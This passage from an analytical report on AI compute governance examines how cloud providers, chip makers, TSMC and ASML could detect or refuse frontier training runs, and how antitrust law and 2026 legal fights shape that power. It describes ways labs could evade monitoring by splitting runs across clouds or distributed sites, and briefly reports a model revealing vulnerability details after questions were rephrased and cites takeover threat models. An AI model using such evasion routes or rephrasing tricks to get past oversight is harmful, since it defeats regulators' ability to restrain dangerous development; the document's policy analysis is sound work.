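Google, Meta and SpaceX can see and stop anything on the machines they own, but an outsider would have to trust each company to report on its own lab. Heim and colleagues recognise this problem and say it also applies to clouds with close financial ties to a lab. The cloud and the lab both profit from rapid progress, so they have unusually strong incentives to agree on a false report.

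Heim and colleagues would apply the same rules to internal computing and add outside inspections and protection for whistleblowers. They also suggest tying compliance to an operating licence. Power probes could help because the company can't forge their readings from software, but Gargiulo and Kulp expect the probes to require physical access and probably a continuous presence on site. The regulator would then do the monitoring, and stopping the project would still require a decision by the company or an order from the government.

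### Splitting the work

A lab could also divide a training run among several clouds so that none of them saw the whole, a tactic known as compute structuring. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) explains why this has become easier. Clusters working on one model have to exchange updates, which used to need fast and frequent communication. The clusters that trained INTELLECT-1 over the internet exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. A cloud could look for this traffic, but without information from other clouds it would struggle to recognise its part of the run.

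*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) makes the strongest sceptical case, which is that frontier runs could become much harder to detect within a decade if distributed training keeps improving. But the runs it cites produced models of up to 10 billion parameters, and a frontier run is much harder to divide into inconspicuous pieces. If a lab split an Astra-sized run among twenty clouds, each would have to supply 12,500 H100-equivalents. Each cloud's share over 90 days would be about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, well below a 10²⁶ threshold, but the lab would be a large customer of every cloud.

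Heim and colleagues therefore recommend recording the rate of computing as well as the total. Suppose a lab rents 60,000 H100s from three clouds in turn, for 30 days each. Each cloud sees only a third of the operations, but it also sees a cluster large enough for a frontier run. If the lab instead splits the run across the three clouds at the same time, they have to compare records to detect it. Egan and Heim ask the US government to explain how clouds can share this information without breaking antitrust law. Sharing would make split runs much harder to hide, but detecting one would require many companies to cooperate.

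### Precision at each layer

The table assumes that the lab rents its computers and that no new law or on-chip mechanism is in force.

| Layer | What it sees | What it can stop | How precisely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | The customer, the chips and hours used, and probably whether the work is training | Running jobs and future access | One customer or one job |
| Chip designer | The buyer, but not the chips' later use | New sales | One buyer, along with everyone who rents from it |
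| Memory maker | The chip designer or manufacturer placing the order | New memory | One buyer's chips, whoever would have used them |
| TSMC | Each chip's designer and design | New batches of chips | One design, whoever would have used it |
| ASML | The manufacturer using each machine | New machines, parts and servicing | One manufacturer, including its phone and PC chips |

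## Work out how soon a refusal would bite

Cloud providers can cut off a lab's access to chips it already uses, while chip companies can only stop supplying new ones. The further up the supply chain a chip company is, the longer its refusal takes to affect the lab.

### From hours to years

A cloud provider can suspend a training run as soon as it decides to. The lab may not lose the run, because labs save copies of a model throughout training and can resume from the latest one. But it has to get that copy out of the provider's storage and find other computers. This can be quick if another company has a working data centre to rent. In May 2026, shortly after Anthropic agreed to rent one from SpaceX, Epoch AI noted reports that Anthropic's compute spending would double within a quarter, from about $3 billion to $6 billion.

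If Nvidia stopped selling chips, the clouds would still have some to install. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it needed about three months to put delivered hardware to work, and by late 2025 it needed only weeks. The gap between sale and use may be longer, because Nvidia can record a sale before the cloud receives anything. By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million of them were running if the gap was one quarter, or 12 million if it was two. So even if every seller had stopped at the end of 2025, the world's running compute would have grown by 25–67%.

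A refusal by TSMC would take longer to affect the labs. If TSMC finished the batches it had already started, new chips would keep leaving its factories for about 16 weeks. Installing the last of them would take another few weeks to three months, so the compute in operation would keep growing for roughly four to seven months.

A refusal by ASML to sell new EUV machines would take the longest to have an effect. A manufacturer has to install and tune each machine before it can print chips for sale, and the delays at TSMC and the clouds begin only after that. Chip production would grow more slowly in later years, but it might not fall unless ASML also stopped servicing the machines already in factories.

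Withholding only the newest generation of chips would also work slowly. Nesov, a forum commenter, predicts in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* that clouds will install most units of an Nvidia system announced for 2027 only in 2029. If this one forecast is right, a lab denied that system would fall behind gradually, because its competitors would also be using older chips for most of that time.

The stock shrinks as chips wear out, but the labs' chips are mostly new. At least 78% of the compute OpenAI used at the end of 2025 had been added within the previous year. If, for illustration, 10% of a lab's chips failed each year and none were replaced, the lab would still have 81% of them after two years and 59% after five. For the first few years, then, a lab cut off from new chips would lose much more from missed growth than from wear.

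### OpenAI with a frozen fleet

OpenAI's recent growth gives an idea of how much a lab could miss. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.743 million at the end of 2025. Suppose it had received no new supply after the end of 2024. A year later, its share of the fleet it actually had would have been

386,000 ÷ 1,743,000 ≈ 22%

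Given the uncertainty in the 2025 figure, this could be from 18% to 31%. If supply had stopped a year earlier, OpenAI would have had 27% of its actual fleet after one year and 6% after two. In either case it would have kept everything it was already using, so a dangerous project small enough to run on the old fleet could have gone ahead.

The example assumes that no cloud gave OpenAI extra capacity. A refusal by TSMC alone would not have stopped OpenAI from getting more. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, so without new chips all users together would have ended the year with about a third of what they had. But OpenAI could have increased its share by outbidding other users for chips that were already running.

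A lab with a frozen fleet can also change what it uses its chips for. In 2025 OpenAI split its compute about evenly between serving users and research, including training. If half of its fleet went to research at the end of that year, research had about 870,000 H100-equivalents. A frozen OpenAI could have had 44% of that amount for research instead of 22% by moving all 386,000 of its older H100-equivalents there, but it would have had to give up most of its revenue.

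Training runs can keep growing for a while too, because the GPT-6 Astra run used only about 5% of the computing capacity that OpenAI probably has now. If that capacity stopped growing today, OpenAI could in principle still use twenty times as much for one run. According to Epoch AI, training compute for frontier models grew four- to fivefold a year, at least until early 2025. At that pace, OpenAI would reach the limit in about two years. In practice, growth would stall sooner, because a run that large would leave no capacity for experiments or customers and would have to link many sites.

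A freeze may set OpenAI back less in 2027 than it would have in 2025, because its computing capacity is expected to grow more slowly. Outside forecasts put the company's data-centre capacity at 5–6 gigawatts at the end of 2026, and its internal forecast for 2027 is a "low double-digit" number. If that means 12 gigawatts, and computing power per gigawatt rises by the same factor as in 2025, a fleet frozen at the end of 2026 would have about a third of the computing power of an unfrozen one a year later.

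### How much better algorithms make up for

A lab with a fixed number of chips can still improve its models by using the chips better. Researchers measure this algorithmic progress by how much less computing it takes to train a model to a given level of capability.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single capability scale by combining their results on 38 benchmarks. They then modelled capability as

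C = k × ln(F) + b

where C is the model's capability, F is the number of operations used to train it, k is how much extra computing helps, and b is the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's LLaMA models, since each family shares the same algorithms and data. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computing needed to reach a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

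e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

At that rate, OpenAI's frozen 386,000 H100-equivalents could have done as much after a year as 2.3 million could at the start. OpenAI actually had 1.74 million by then, so a year of better algorithms would have increased what it could do by more than the added compute did. But OpenAI would have had the better algorithms with the full 1.74 million too, and could still have done about 4.5 times as much as with the frozen 386,000.

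The sixfold figure is very uncertain, mainly because the three LLaMA families give different values of k. Ho and colleagues made a second estimate using only the models with the best algorithms at each date, whether or not they were the most capable.

| Estimate | Yearly gain | What 386,000 H100-equivalents would match after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Most capable models, lowest | 1× | 0.39 million |
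| Most capable models, central | 6× | 2.3 million |
| Most capable models, highest | 50× | 19 million |
| Best algorithms, lowest | 3× | 1.2 million |
| Best algorithms, central | 9× | 3.5 million |
| Best algorithms, highest | 40× | 15 million |

The highest figures come from the LLaMA 3.1 family, which Ho and colleagues trust less than the other two. Ho and colleagues also assume that efficiency improves equally fast for small and large training runs, which they didn't have enough data to test.

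Their model also gives a rough estimate of how much a freeze would slow a lab. The leading models gained about 0.55 points a year on the capability scale, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. With training compute fixed, better algorithms alone would add about 0.3 points a year, so a lab would need about 22 months to make a normal year's progress. The estimates for fixed compute range from 0.1 to 0.5 points a year, so it could take anywhere from 13 months to five and a half years. The slowdown might also start late, since a lab can enlarge its training runs for a while without adding chips.

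### Finding better algorithms takes compute

These estimates assume that a frozen lab would find better algorithms as quickly as before, but it probably wouldn't, because researchers test new methods on the same chips. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60–80% of overall AI progress to algorithms and lists compute for experiments as one of the inputs. A refusal that left a lab short of compute for experiments could therefore slow the larger part of its progress as well as limit the size of its models. If only one lab were frozen, it could still copy methods that other labs published.

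Some improvements also work better in larger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of a model for each piece of text. In his made-up figures, it multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in a small run and by 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. A lab that couldn't enlarge its runs would miss most of that gain.

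Davidson thinks the effect is small, though, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and their runs don't grow much between measurements. In another made-up example, a company triples the size of its runs in a year and measures an efficiency gain of about 3.3. If it had kept its runs the same size, the gain would have been 2.5. With numbers like these, a lab that couldn't increase the size of its runs would still get most of the efficiency gain.

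*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a cap on the share of compute that labs spend on making models more capable. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would cause a one-year delay to an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid progress in which AI systems improve their successors. In their example, a lab without a cap spends 64% of its compute on such research, so the cap would leave it with less than a quarter of that. This is about as deep a cut as OpenAI's 22%, but it would happen at once, while a stop on new chips would take a year to have the same effect. Larsen and Dean think a one-year delay would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to set up more durable rules.

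### Frontier models that used less compute than expected

In December 2026 Anthropic gave the clearest evidence so far that training a frontier model need not take most of a lab's chips. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responds to OpenAI's proposal for limits on AI development. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in any one run.

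This is a modest amount of computing for a frontier lab. Heim and colleagues' estimate of 60,000 H100s for 90 days implies that OpenAI could have done it in two weeks with its whole fleet at the end of 2024. A year later, each of the five largest labs had more compute than that fleet. Stopping the supply of new chips therefore couldn't prevent any of them from doing a run of this size, and only a refusal that took away chips they were already using could.

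But Kaplan also says that compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Labs need a lot of it for experiments, for generating synthetic data (training material written by models) and for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Chip suppliers may therefore have little power over a lab's next training run but considerable power over how quickly the lab works out what to do in later ones.

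*backslashN's Shortform* (2026) calls the disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters, because smaller, unmonitored ones may soon be enough for dangerous models. Nesov replied that Anthropic was describing only most of its models, so the strongest, such as Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10²⁶ operations. If so, the best models still require larger runs, but some models close behind them do not.

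Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, expects algorithmic progress to speed up as AI systems do more of the research, even if training runs grow little. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for regulating large developers' models from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take 10²⁵ in about 15 months. A regulator would then have to lower the threshold again to cover equally capable models.

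### Why the timing of training matters

Suppliers have much more power over a model that a lab has yet to train than over a finished one. *The Closing Window*, by Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development. Barnett says that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, while a few are enough to run it. A refusal that left a lab with 1% of its chips could therefore prevent it from training its next model but still leave plenty for running its last one.

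Serving the public takes far more chips, because many copies have to run at once. If one copy needs eight chips, a fleet of 386,000 chips could run about 48,000 copies. A cloud could therefore shut down most of a lab's commercial service, but the lab could keep using the model internally. Barnett is especially worried about models that can do AI research, since they could make rapid algorithmic progress just by running. Cutting off new chips would do little to interrupt that work.

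A finished model is also hard to get rid of. The weights of the largest openly available models, which are the numbers that training adjusts, take up around one terabyte, so they fit on an ordinary hard drive. Training leaves many copies on different machines. Barnett says that even if a lab deleted them all, nobody knows how to prove this to other countries. He therefore thinks preventing the training of a dangerous model would be far easier than containing one afterwards.

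Chip suppliers also lose leverage the longer they wait. Barnett considers it much easier to track new chips as they leave a few factories than to find chips that have already been sold. The world's stock of compute tripled in 2025, so two-thirds of the compute at the end of the year was less than a year old. Chip makers could have stopped that compute from being built by refusing at the start of the year, but by the end they no longer controlled it. Barnett also warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips first. Labs and clouds could do the same if a supplier announced its refusal in advance.

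### Training on many small clusters

Cloud providers' leverage depends partly on a lab needing a large cluster. Distributed training splits a run over several sites, which can hide it. It could also mean that more providers would have to refuse before the run was blocked, because the lab could rent from many small providers and replace any that refused.

Better algorithms would make this easier. A lab that divided a run of 10²⁶ operations equally among twenty sites would need 3,000 H100s at each site for 90 days. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, the lab could train an equally capable model with 500 H100s per site after one year and about 80 after two. It would actually need more chips than this, because splitting the work reduces efficiency. But far more companies can offer 80 chips than 3,000, so refusals by a few large clouds would become less effective.

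The public demonstrations of distributed training described earlier were still far from this, producing models of up to 10 billion parameters. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of text, in the training data. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens would therefore take 6 × 10²² operations, less than a thousandth of 10²⁶. Barnett notes that frontier companies and smaller groups were still publishing research on more efficient methods in 2026. He treats distributed training of a catastrophically dangerous model as a future possibility that depends on further advances.

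Barnett suggests several responses if those advances come. Governments could limit how much memory an unmonitored cluster may have, or require monitoring of smaller clusters. They could also have intelligence agencies search for the clusters, or ask internet providers to look for the data traffic of a distributed run, although a skilled developer might disguise it. All of these would require more people and companies to cooperate, so a correction would depend on more decisions.

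### What would be hard to undo

Barnett lists fifteen ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and rates how easily each could be reversed. They fall into four groups: losing control of the hardware, training thresholds that stop working, the existence of dangerous models, and political obstacles. He thinks governments could recover from some, such as tampering with chip monitors or lobbying by AI companies. Advances in distributed training and the spread of untracked chips would be difficult to reverse, and algorithmic progress and the release of a dangerous model almost impossible.

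Keeping chip manufacturing concentrated is therefore not enough to preserve supplier leverage. Even if TSMC remained the only maker of frontier AI processors, better algorithms and a growing stock of chips could make its refusal less and less effective against a single project. Barnett doubts that anyone will recognise the point of no return in advance, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or can tell before training exactly what a model will be able to do. He therefore recommends acting early. By the time a supplier has clear proof of danger, the lab may already have enough chips or have finished the model.

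## Judge whether suppliers would refuse, and who could make them

Suppliers have the most power over a lab before anyone can prove that its project is dangerous. Whether they would act on uncertain evidence depends largely on how much they would lose by refusing to supply the lab, and on whether a government told them to refuse.

### Suppliers that own part of their customers

Amazon, Google and Microsoft each invest in Anthropic, rent it computers, sell its Claude models to their customers and compete with it. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) put Google's stake at about 14% in June, with a contractual cap of 15%. Amazon doesn't disclose its percentage, but estimates based on its filings put it in the mid-to-high teens. With Anthropic valued at $965 billion, Google's stake was worth roughly $135 billion and Amazon's $135–160 billion. Microsoft committed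 $5 billion and Nvidia $10 billion in late 2025, so Anthropic's investors include the largest chip designer as well as three cloud providers.

If refusing to supply Anthropic ruined it, Google and Amazon would lose far more as shareholders than as suppliers. At the minimum rates in its contracts, Anthropic would need about eight years to pay Google as much as Google's stake is worth, and at least twelve to do the same for Amazon. Amazon booked $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains from its Anthropic holdings in the first quarter of 2026.

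OpenAI's suppliers have similar ties. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, though later funding rounds have presumably reduced that share. In February 2026 OpenAI announced investments of up to $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from Nvidia. In 2025 AMD gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to about a tenth of AMD's shares as OpenAI installs AMD's chips. Oracle has no comparable stake, but it has raised billions of dollars to build data centres for OpenAI.

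Two of the three largest suppliers to each of these two labs also own shares in it, and Amazon owns shares in both labs. These stakes make the suppliers less likely to refuse, but don't give them control of the labs. For example, part of Amazon's stake in Anthropic is preferred stock without voting rights.

### What a refusal would cost

A supplier that cared only about money might still refuse, because a catastrophe would hurt it too. Suppose a catastrophe would cost the supplier an amount V, and a lab's project makes one more likely by d. Refusing costs the supplier R in lost sales and share value, and has a probability q of stopping the project. Refusing then pays if

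q × d × V > R

In an invented example, a cloud company worth $3 trillion would lose everything in a catastrophe and $60 billion by refusing to supply a lab's project. If refusing is certain to stop the project, it makes financial sense when the project adds more than 2 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. If the lab could probably rent elsewhere, so that refusing has only a 10% chance of stopping the project (q = 10%), the project would have to add more than 20 points. A supplier that others can replace therefore has little reason to accept the loss. The calculation leaves out the harm to everyone else, which a self-interested supplier would ignore.

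A refusal by TSMC would be much harder to get around, which raises q. But R is also much larger for TSMC, because it might have to turn away a large part of Nvidia's business to stop one lab.

A supplier may still be more willing to stop a project than the lab running it. A lab that gives up its best model loses its main product, and its managers have often spent years arguing that they can build such models safely. A cloud provider can rent the same chips to someone else, especially when chips are scarce, as they were in early 2026. If it holds no shares in the lab, it might then lose little more than the time it takes to find another customer.

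But a cloud provider that competes with the lab may also refuse to supply it for commercial reasons rather than safety. If Google cut off Anthropic, it would bear about 14% of the fall in Anthropic's value, but its own Gemini models might win many of Anthropic's customers. People would reasonably wonder whether a warning from Google was about safety, and that suspicion could make even an honest supplier hesitate to cut off a lab.

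### What the contracts allow

Kahn reports that Anthropic has to pay for much of the computing it has ordered even if it doesn't use it. In the first half of 2026 it spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development, or about $1.6 billion a month. If it paused that research, it would still owe much of the bill, so a voluntary pause would be expensive for Anthropic but fairly cheap for its cloud providers. A provider that refuses service presumably gives up the income and may have to pay damages. A worried provider therefore has good reason to press Anthropic privately to pause before it considers refusing service.

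The agreements with SpaceX are easier to leave. SpaceX's stock-market filing in May described payments through May 2029, but its head, Elon Musk, said the company had not committed to a multi-year lease. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* reports that he described a 180-day lease, after which either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, and said SpaceX had asked for the short term. *Anthropic and SpaceX*, published by Cape Fear Advisors in October, explains that later agreements contain terms that delay the exit.

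The older of SpaceX's two sites near Memphis holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents. At the utilisation that Heim and colleagues assume, it could perform about 5 × 10²⁶ operations during the 90-day notice period, five times as many as most of the training runs behind Anthropic's 2026 models. A lab that expected to lose the site could use that time to finish its model and copy it elsewhere.

Musk also claimed that SpaceX had the right to take its computers back if Claude did anything to "harm humanity". In the same posts, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, he said he had spent time with senior Anthropic staff to learn how they make sure Claude is "good for humanity", and was impressed. Euronews (2026) noted that the right to take the computers back did not appear in the press release, and that nobody had confirmed whether it was in the contract. If it isn't, SpaceX could still end the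 lease for any reason, but it would have to give notice. The two companies would also probably disagree about when the condition applied, because "harm humanity" is vague.

The exit clause is just as useful for commercial purposes. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya argued in November that if computing became scarcer, SpaceX could cancel and offer Anthropic a new contract at two or three times the price. Musk replied that the clause works both ways, since SpaceX would lose revenue if computing became cheap, as IT之家's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026) reports. SpaceX's agreements with Google and the AI developer Reflection AI have similar clauses.

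Some contract terms let only the customer leave. Cape Fear Advisors, in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, describes one that let Google leave its SpaceX agreement, or take fewer chips for a lower fee, if SpaceX missed a September delivery date. A supplier couldn't use such a term to stop serving a lab.

### Why rivals can't simply agree to refuse

In the United States a company can usually choose its own customers, although a monopolist that refuses a customer to protect its monopoly may face a lawsuit. An agreement among competitors to refuse a customer is a group boycott, and courts treat some boycotts as illegal without weighing their benefits. Customers who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses.

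A concern for safety may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the antitrust laws don't let competitors decide for themselves that competition is harmful.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.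 The subscribers may well lose, since supporting the same policy in public is weak evidence of a secret deal. But a private agreement among Amazon, Google and SpaceX to stop serving Anthropic would be far riskier legally than those public statements, especially as Google and SpaceX would be removing a competitor.

Antitrust law matters most for the cloud providers, because several of them would have to refuse service to cut off either of the big labs that rent their computing power. Each provider may be willing to refuse if it can be sure that the others will, but asking them for that assurance is legally dangerous. The law therefore pushes the providers to decide separately, which makes a joint refusal least likely.

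TSMC doesn't need anyone's agreement to refuse, so it avoids the boycott problem. Cloud providers could cooperate fairly safely by jointly asking Congress or a regulator to order them all to stop serving a lab. American courts protect companies that make such joint requests, even if the government action would hurt a competitor. But the decision would then belong to the government.

### When clouds have cut off a customer

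On 9 January 2021, three days after a crowd stormed the US Capitol, Amazon told the social network Parler that it would stop hosting the site the next day. Amazon said Parler had broken its hosting terms by failing to remove posts that encouraged violence. Apple and Google removed Parler's app from their stores at about the same time. Parler sued Amazon, claiming among other things that it had conspired with Twitter, a Parler competitor. A federal judge found little evidence of this and declined to order Amazon to restore the service. Parler took about five weeks to return with a smaller host.

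The attack on the Capitol gave each of these companies a reason to act, so they didn't need an agreement. A visible AI accident might have a similar effect. Parler needed only ordinary servers, which many companies rent out, and it was still offline for five weeks. A frontier lab would need hundreds of thousands of AI chips in working data centres, so replacing a main supplier would probably take much longer.

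Microsoft acted more slowly in 2025. In August, the Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft investigated, and on 25 September it announced that it had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. The company said it had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the customer's data, much as Heim and colleagues propose for AI training. It kept its other contracts with the Israeli defence ministry.

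The seven-week delay reduced the effect of Microsoft's action. According to the Guardian, the unit moved its data out within days of the first report and planned to store it with Amazon. A lab under investigation could move a finished model in the same way. Microsoft acted only after journalists published evidence and its own employees protested. The case therefore shows that a cloud provider can enforce its terms against a powerful customer, but it is little evidence of whether a provider would look for violations unprompted.

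In June 2026, Amazon helped get two frontier models taken offline without refusing Anthropic any chips. Media reports say Amazon's researchers tested Anthropic's newly released Fable 5 and found that rephrasing a question was enough to make it reveal information about software vulnerabilities. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the researchers took this finding to the White House. The Commerce Department then barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both models offline for everyone.

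Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and said competing models could find the same information. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the ability a normal feature of any model that writes secure code. Analysts also disagreed about Amazon's motives. Amazon may have been genuinely alarmed, and some reports suggest it told Anthropic first. But Amazon also sells competing models, and one analyst said it would often see Anthropic as an enemy.

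Whatever Amazon's motives, the case suggests that suppliers may be more useful for reporting danger than for refusing service. A company that sells a lab's models can test them, which gives it better evidence of danger than billing records do. Going to the government also spared Amazon from breaking a contract or coordinating with Google and SpaceX. But the correction didn't last, and Anthropic was selling successors to both models by November.

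### The Pentagon tries to cut off Anthropic

The US government's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude is the closest thing to a test of whether a state can make suppliers abandon an American frontier lab. It is an awkward test because the government objected that Anthropic's restrictions were too strict.

The Pentagon had used Claude under terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 it asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop them too, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs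 out of sensitive computer systems. The Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide its services without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

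Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia all do business with the military, so the announcement, taken literally, required the cloud providers to stop renting computers to Anthropic and Nvidia to stop dealing with it at all. Adam Conner, a policy analyst, called this "the equivalent of the death penalty for Claude" (Defense One, 2026). Bloomberg's *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic’s AI Business* reported that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said Nvidia, Amazon and Google would have to sell their shares in Anthropic. Lawyers call this a secondary boycott, because it punishes third parties for dealing with the target. It would have worked much like TSMC refusing to sell to Nvidia unless Nvidia cut off one lab's cloud providers, but using military contracts as pressure instead of chips.

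The big clouds kept working with Anthropic. The formal notice Anthropic received on 4 March was much narrower than Hegseth's announcement. Amodei said it applied only where customers used Claude as a "direct part of" their military contracts, Fortune (2026) reported. So it limited what the Pentagon and its contractors could buy from Anthropic, but didn't stop clouds from selling to Anthropic. Microsoft's lawyers concluded that Claude could stay available to all Microsoft customers except the Pentagon, CNN reported. Google and Amazon reached similar conclusions, according to *Tech giants say Anthropic tools will remain available for nondefense work* (2026).

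The cloud providers had reasons other than courage to keep this customer. They had large investments to protect, and legal commentators had pointed out almost immediately that Hegseth's announcement went beyond his authority, as an analysis in Just Security argued. The providers would probably have responded differently to a lawful order. But the episode does show that a minister's public demand isn't enough to make suppliers give up a customer this valuable.

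The threat had more effect on companies that only bought Claude. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Buyers can change models fairly easily. Anthropic feared losing billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, but its revenue for the first half of the year rose by 1,300%, to $16.28 billion.

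Anthropic's suppliers also increased their commitments. In April, Google promised to invest up to $40 billion more, and in May, SpaceX, which launches military satellites, began renting to Anthropic. By then, a court had blocked the boycott.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's actions on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. The government conceded that no law authorised the ban on commercial activity. Lin found that the rest of the campaign was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. The government said it feared Anthropic would sabotage its models, but Anthropic could not access or alter a model once it was running on military systems. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, a Pentagon official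 emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite conclusion about the second law on 25 September. The judges voted two to one to let the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the contract allowed.

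The judges disagreed about whether a supply-chain risk requires bad intentions. The law covers anyone who might "sabotage" a system or "otherwise manipulate" its design in order to "deny" or "disrupt" its use. The majority took "manipulate" to mean operating or controlling something skilfully, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it, so Anthropic's actions counted regardless of its reasons. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant deliberate subversion carried out by deception. She wrote that, on the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon considers unreasonable counts as a risk. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), written for a trade association of technology companies, warns that the ruling could turn a defence against foreign spies into a means of coercing suppliers.

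The same reasoning could make cloud providers less willing to refuse. Suppose Amazon stopped serving a lab on safety grounds, and this disrupted a model that the military was using. The Pentagon might argue that Amazon had "denied" the use of a system and exclude the company from future contracts. No court has considered such a case, but a cautious lawyer at Amazon would have to mention the risk.

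On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has overturned three major panel rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own work, but the California ruling prevents it from enforcing the wider boycott.

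Lin noted that the Pentagon could get around such rulings because it has broad freedom to choose its contractors. It could punish companies that deal with Anthropic by quietly giving them no new contracts, which a court would find much harder to detect than a public order. The danger to a cloud provider would depend on how much it earned from the military and how easily the Pentagon could replace it.

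### Counting governments instead of companies

If a government can give a lawful order, the number of companies matters much less. The table groups the companies counted earlier according to which government has the most direct power over them.

| Layer | Companies | Home governments | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceX | United States | 1 |
| Clouds | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, SpaceX | United States | 1 |
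| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD | United States | 1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | 2 |
| Manufacture | TSMC | Taiwan | 1 |
| EUV lithography | ASML | Netherlands | 1 |

The United States could stop all six large owners of data centres, or all four main chip designers, with one set of orders. It can also influence the foreign companies, because its export rules cover many products that contain American technology. No other government can affect as much of the supply chain.

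But all five labs are American too. A government that can order six clouds to refuse service can also order five labs to stop, and the labs know far more about their own projects than the clouds do. Acting through suppliers therefore doesn't reduce the number of governments needed to stop an American lab. It is more useful for enforcing an order that a lab has ignored, since a cloud can disconnect the computers without the lab's cooperation.

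The two attempts of 2026 suggest that ordering the developer directly is also faster than going through its suppliers. Anthropic took two models offline after an order about those models, but no major cloud provider dropped the company after the demand that suppliers abandon it. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the order relied on export law and the demand had no legal basis. The order also covered who could use the models, which is easier to control than what a lab does with them internally.

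A government with power over a supplier may still lack a law suited to making it cut off a lab. The supply-chain laws let the government decide what goes into its own systems. The Defense Production Act mainly compels companies to supply things, so a government that wanted a dangerous project to continue might use it to overrule a cloud that refused. Export controls worked in June because the models had foreign users, but they would be a less obvious way to stop a training run in Texas. Congress could require clouds to cut off a lab after a finding of danger. Until it does, any order to cut off a lab is likely to end up in court.

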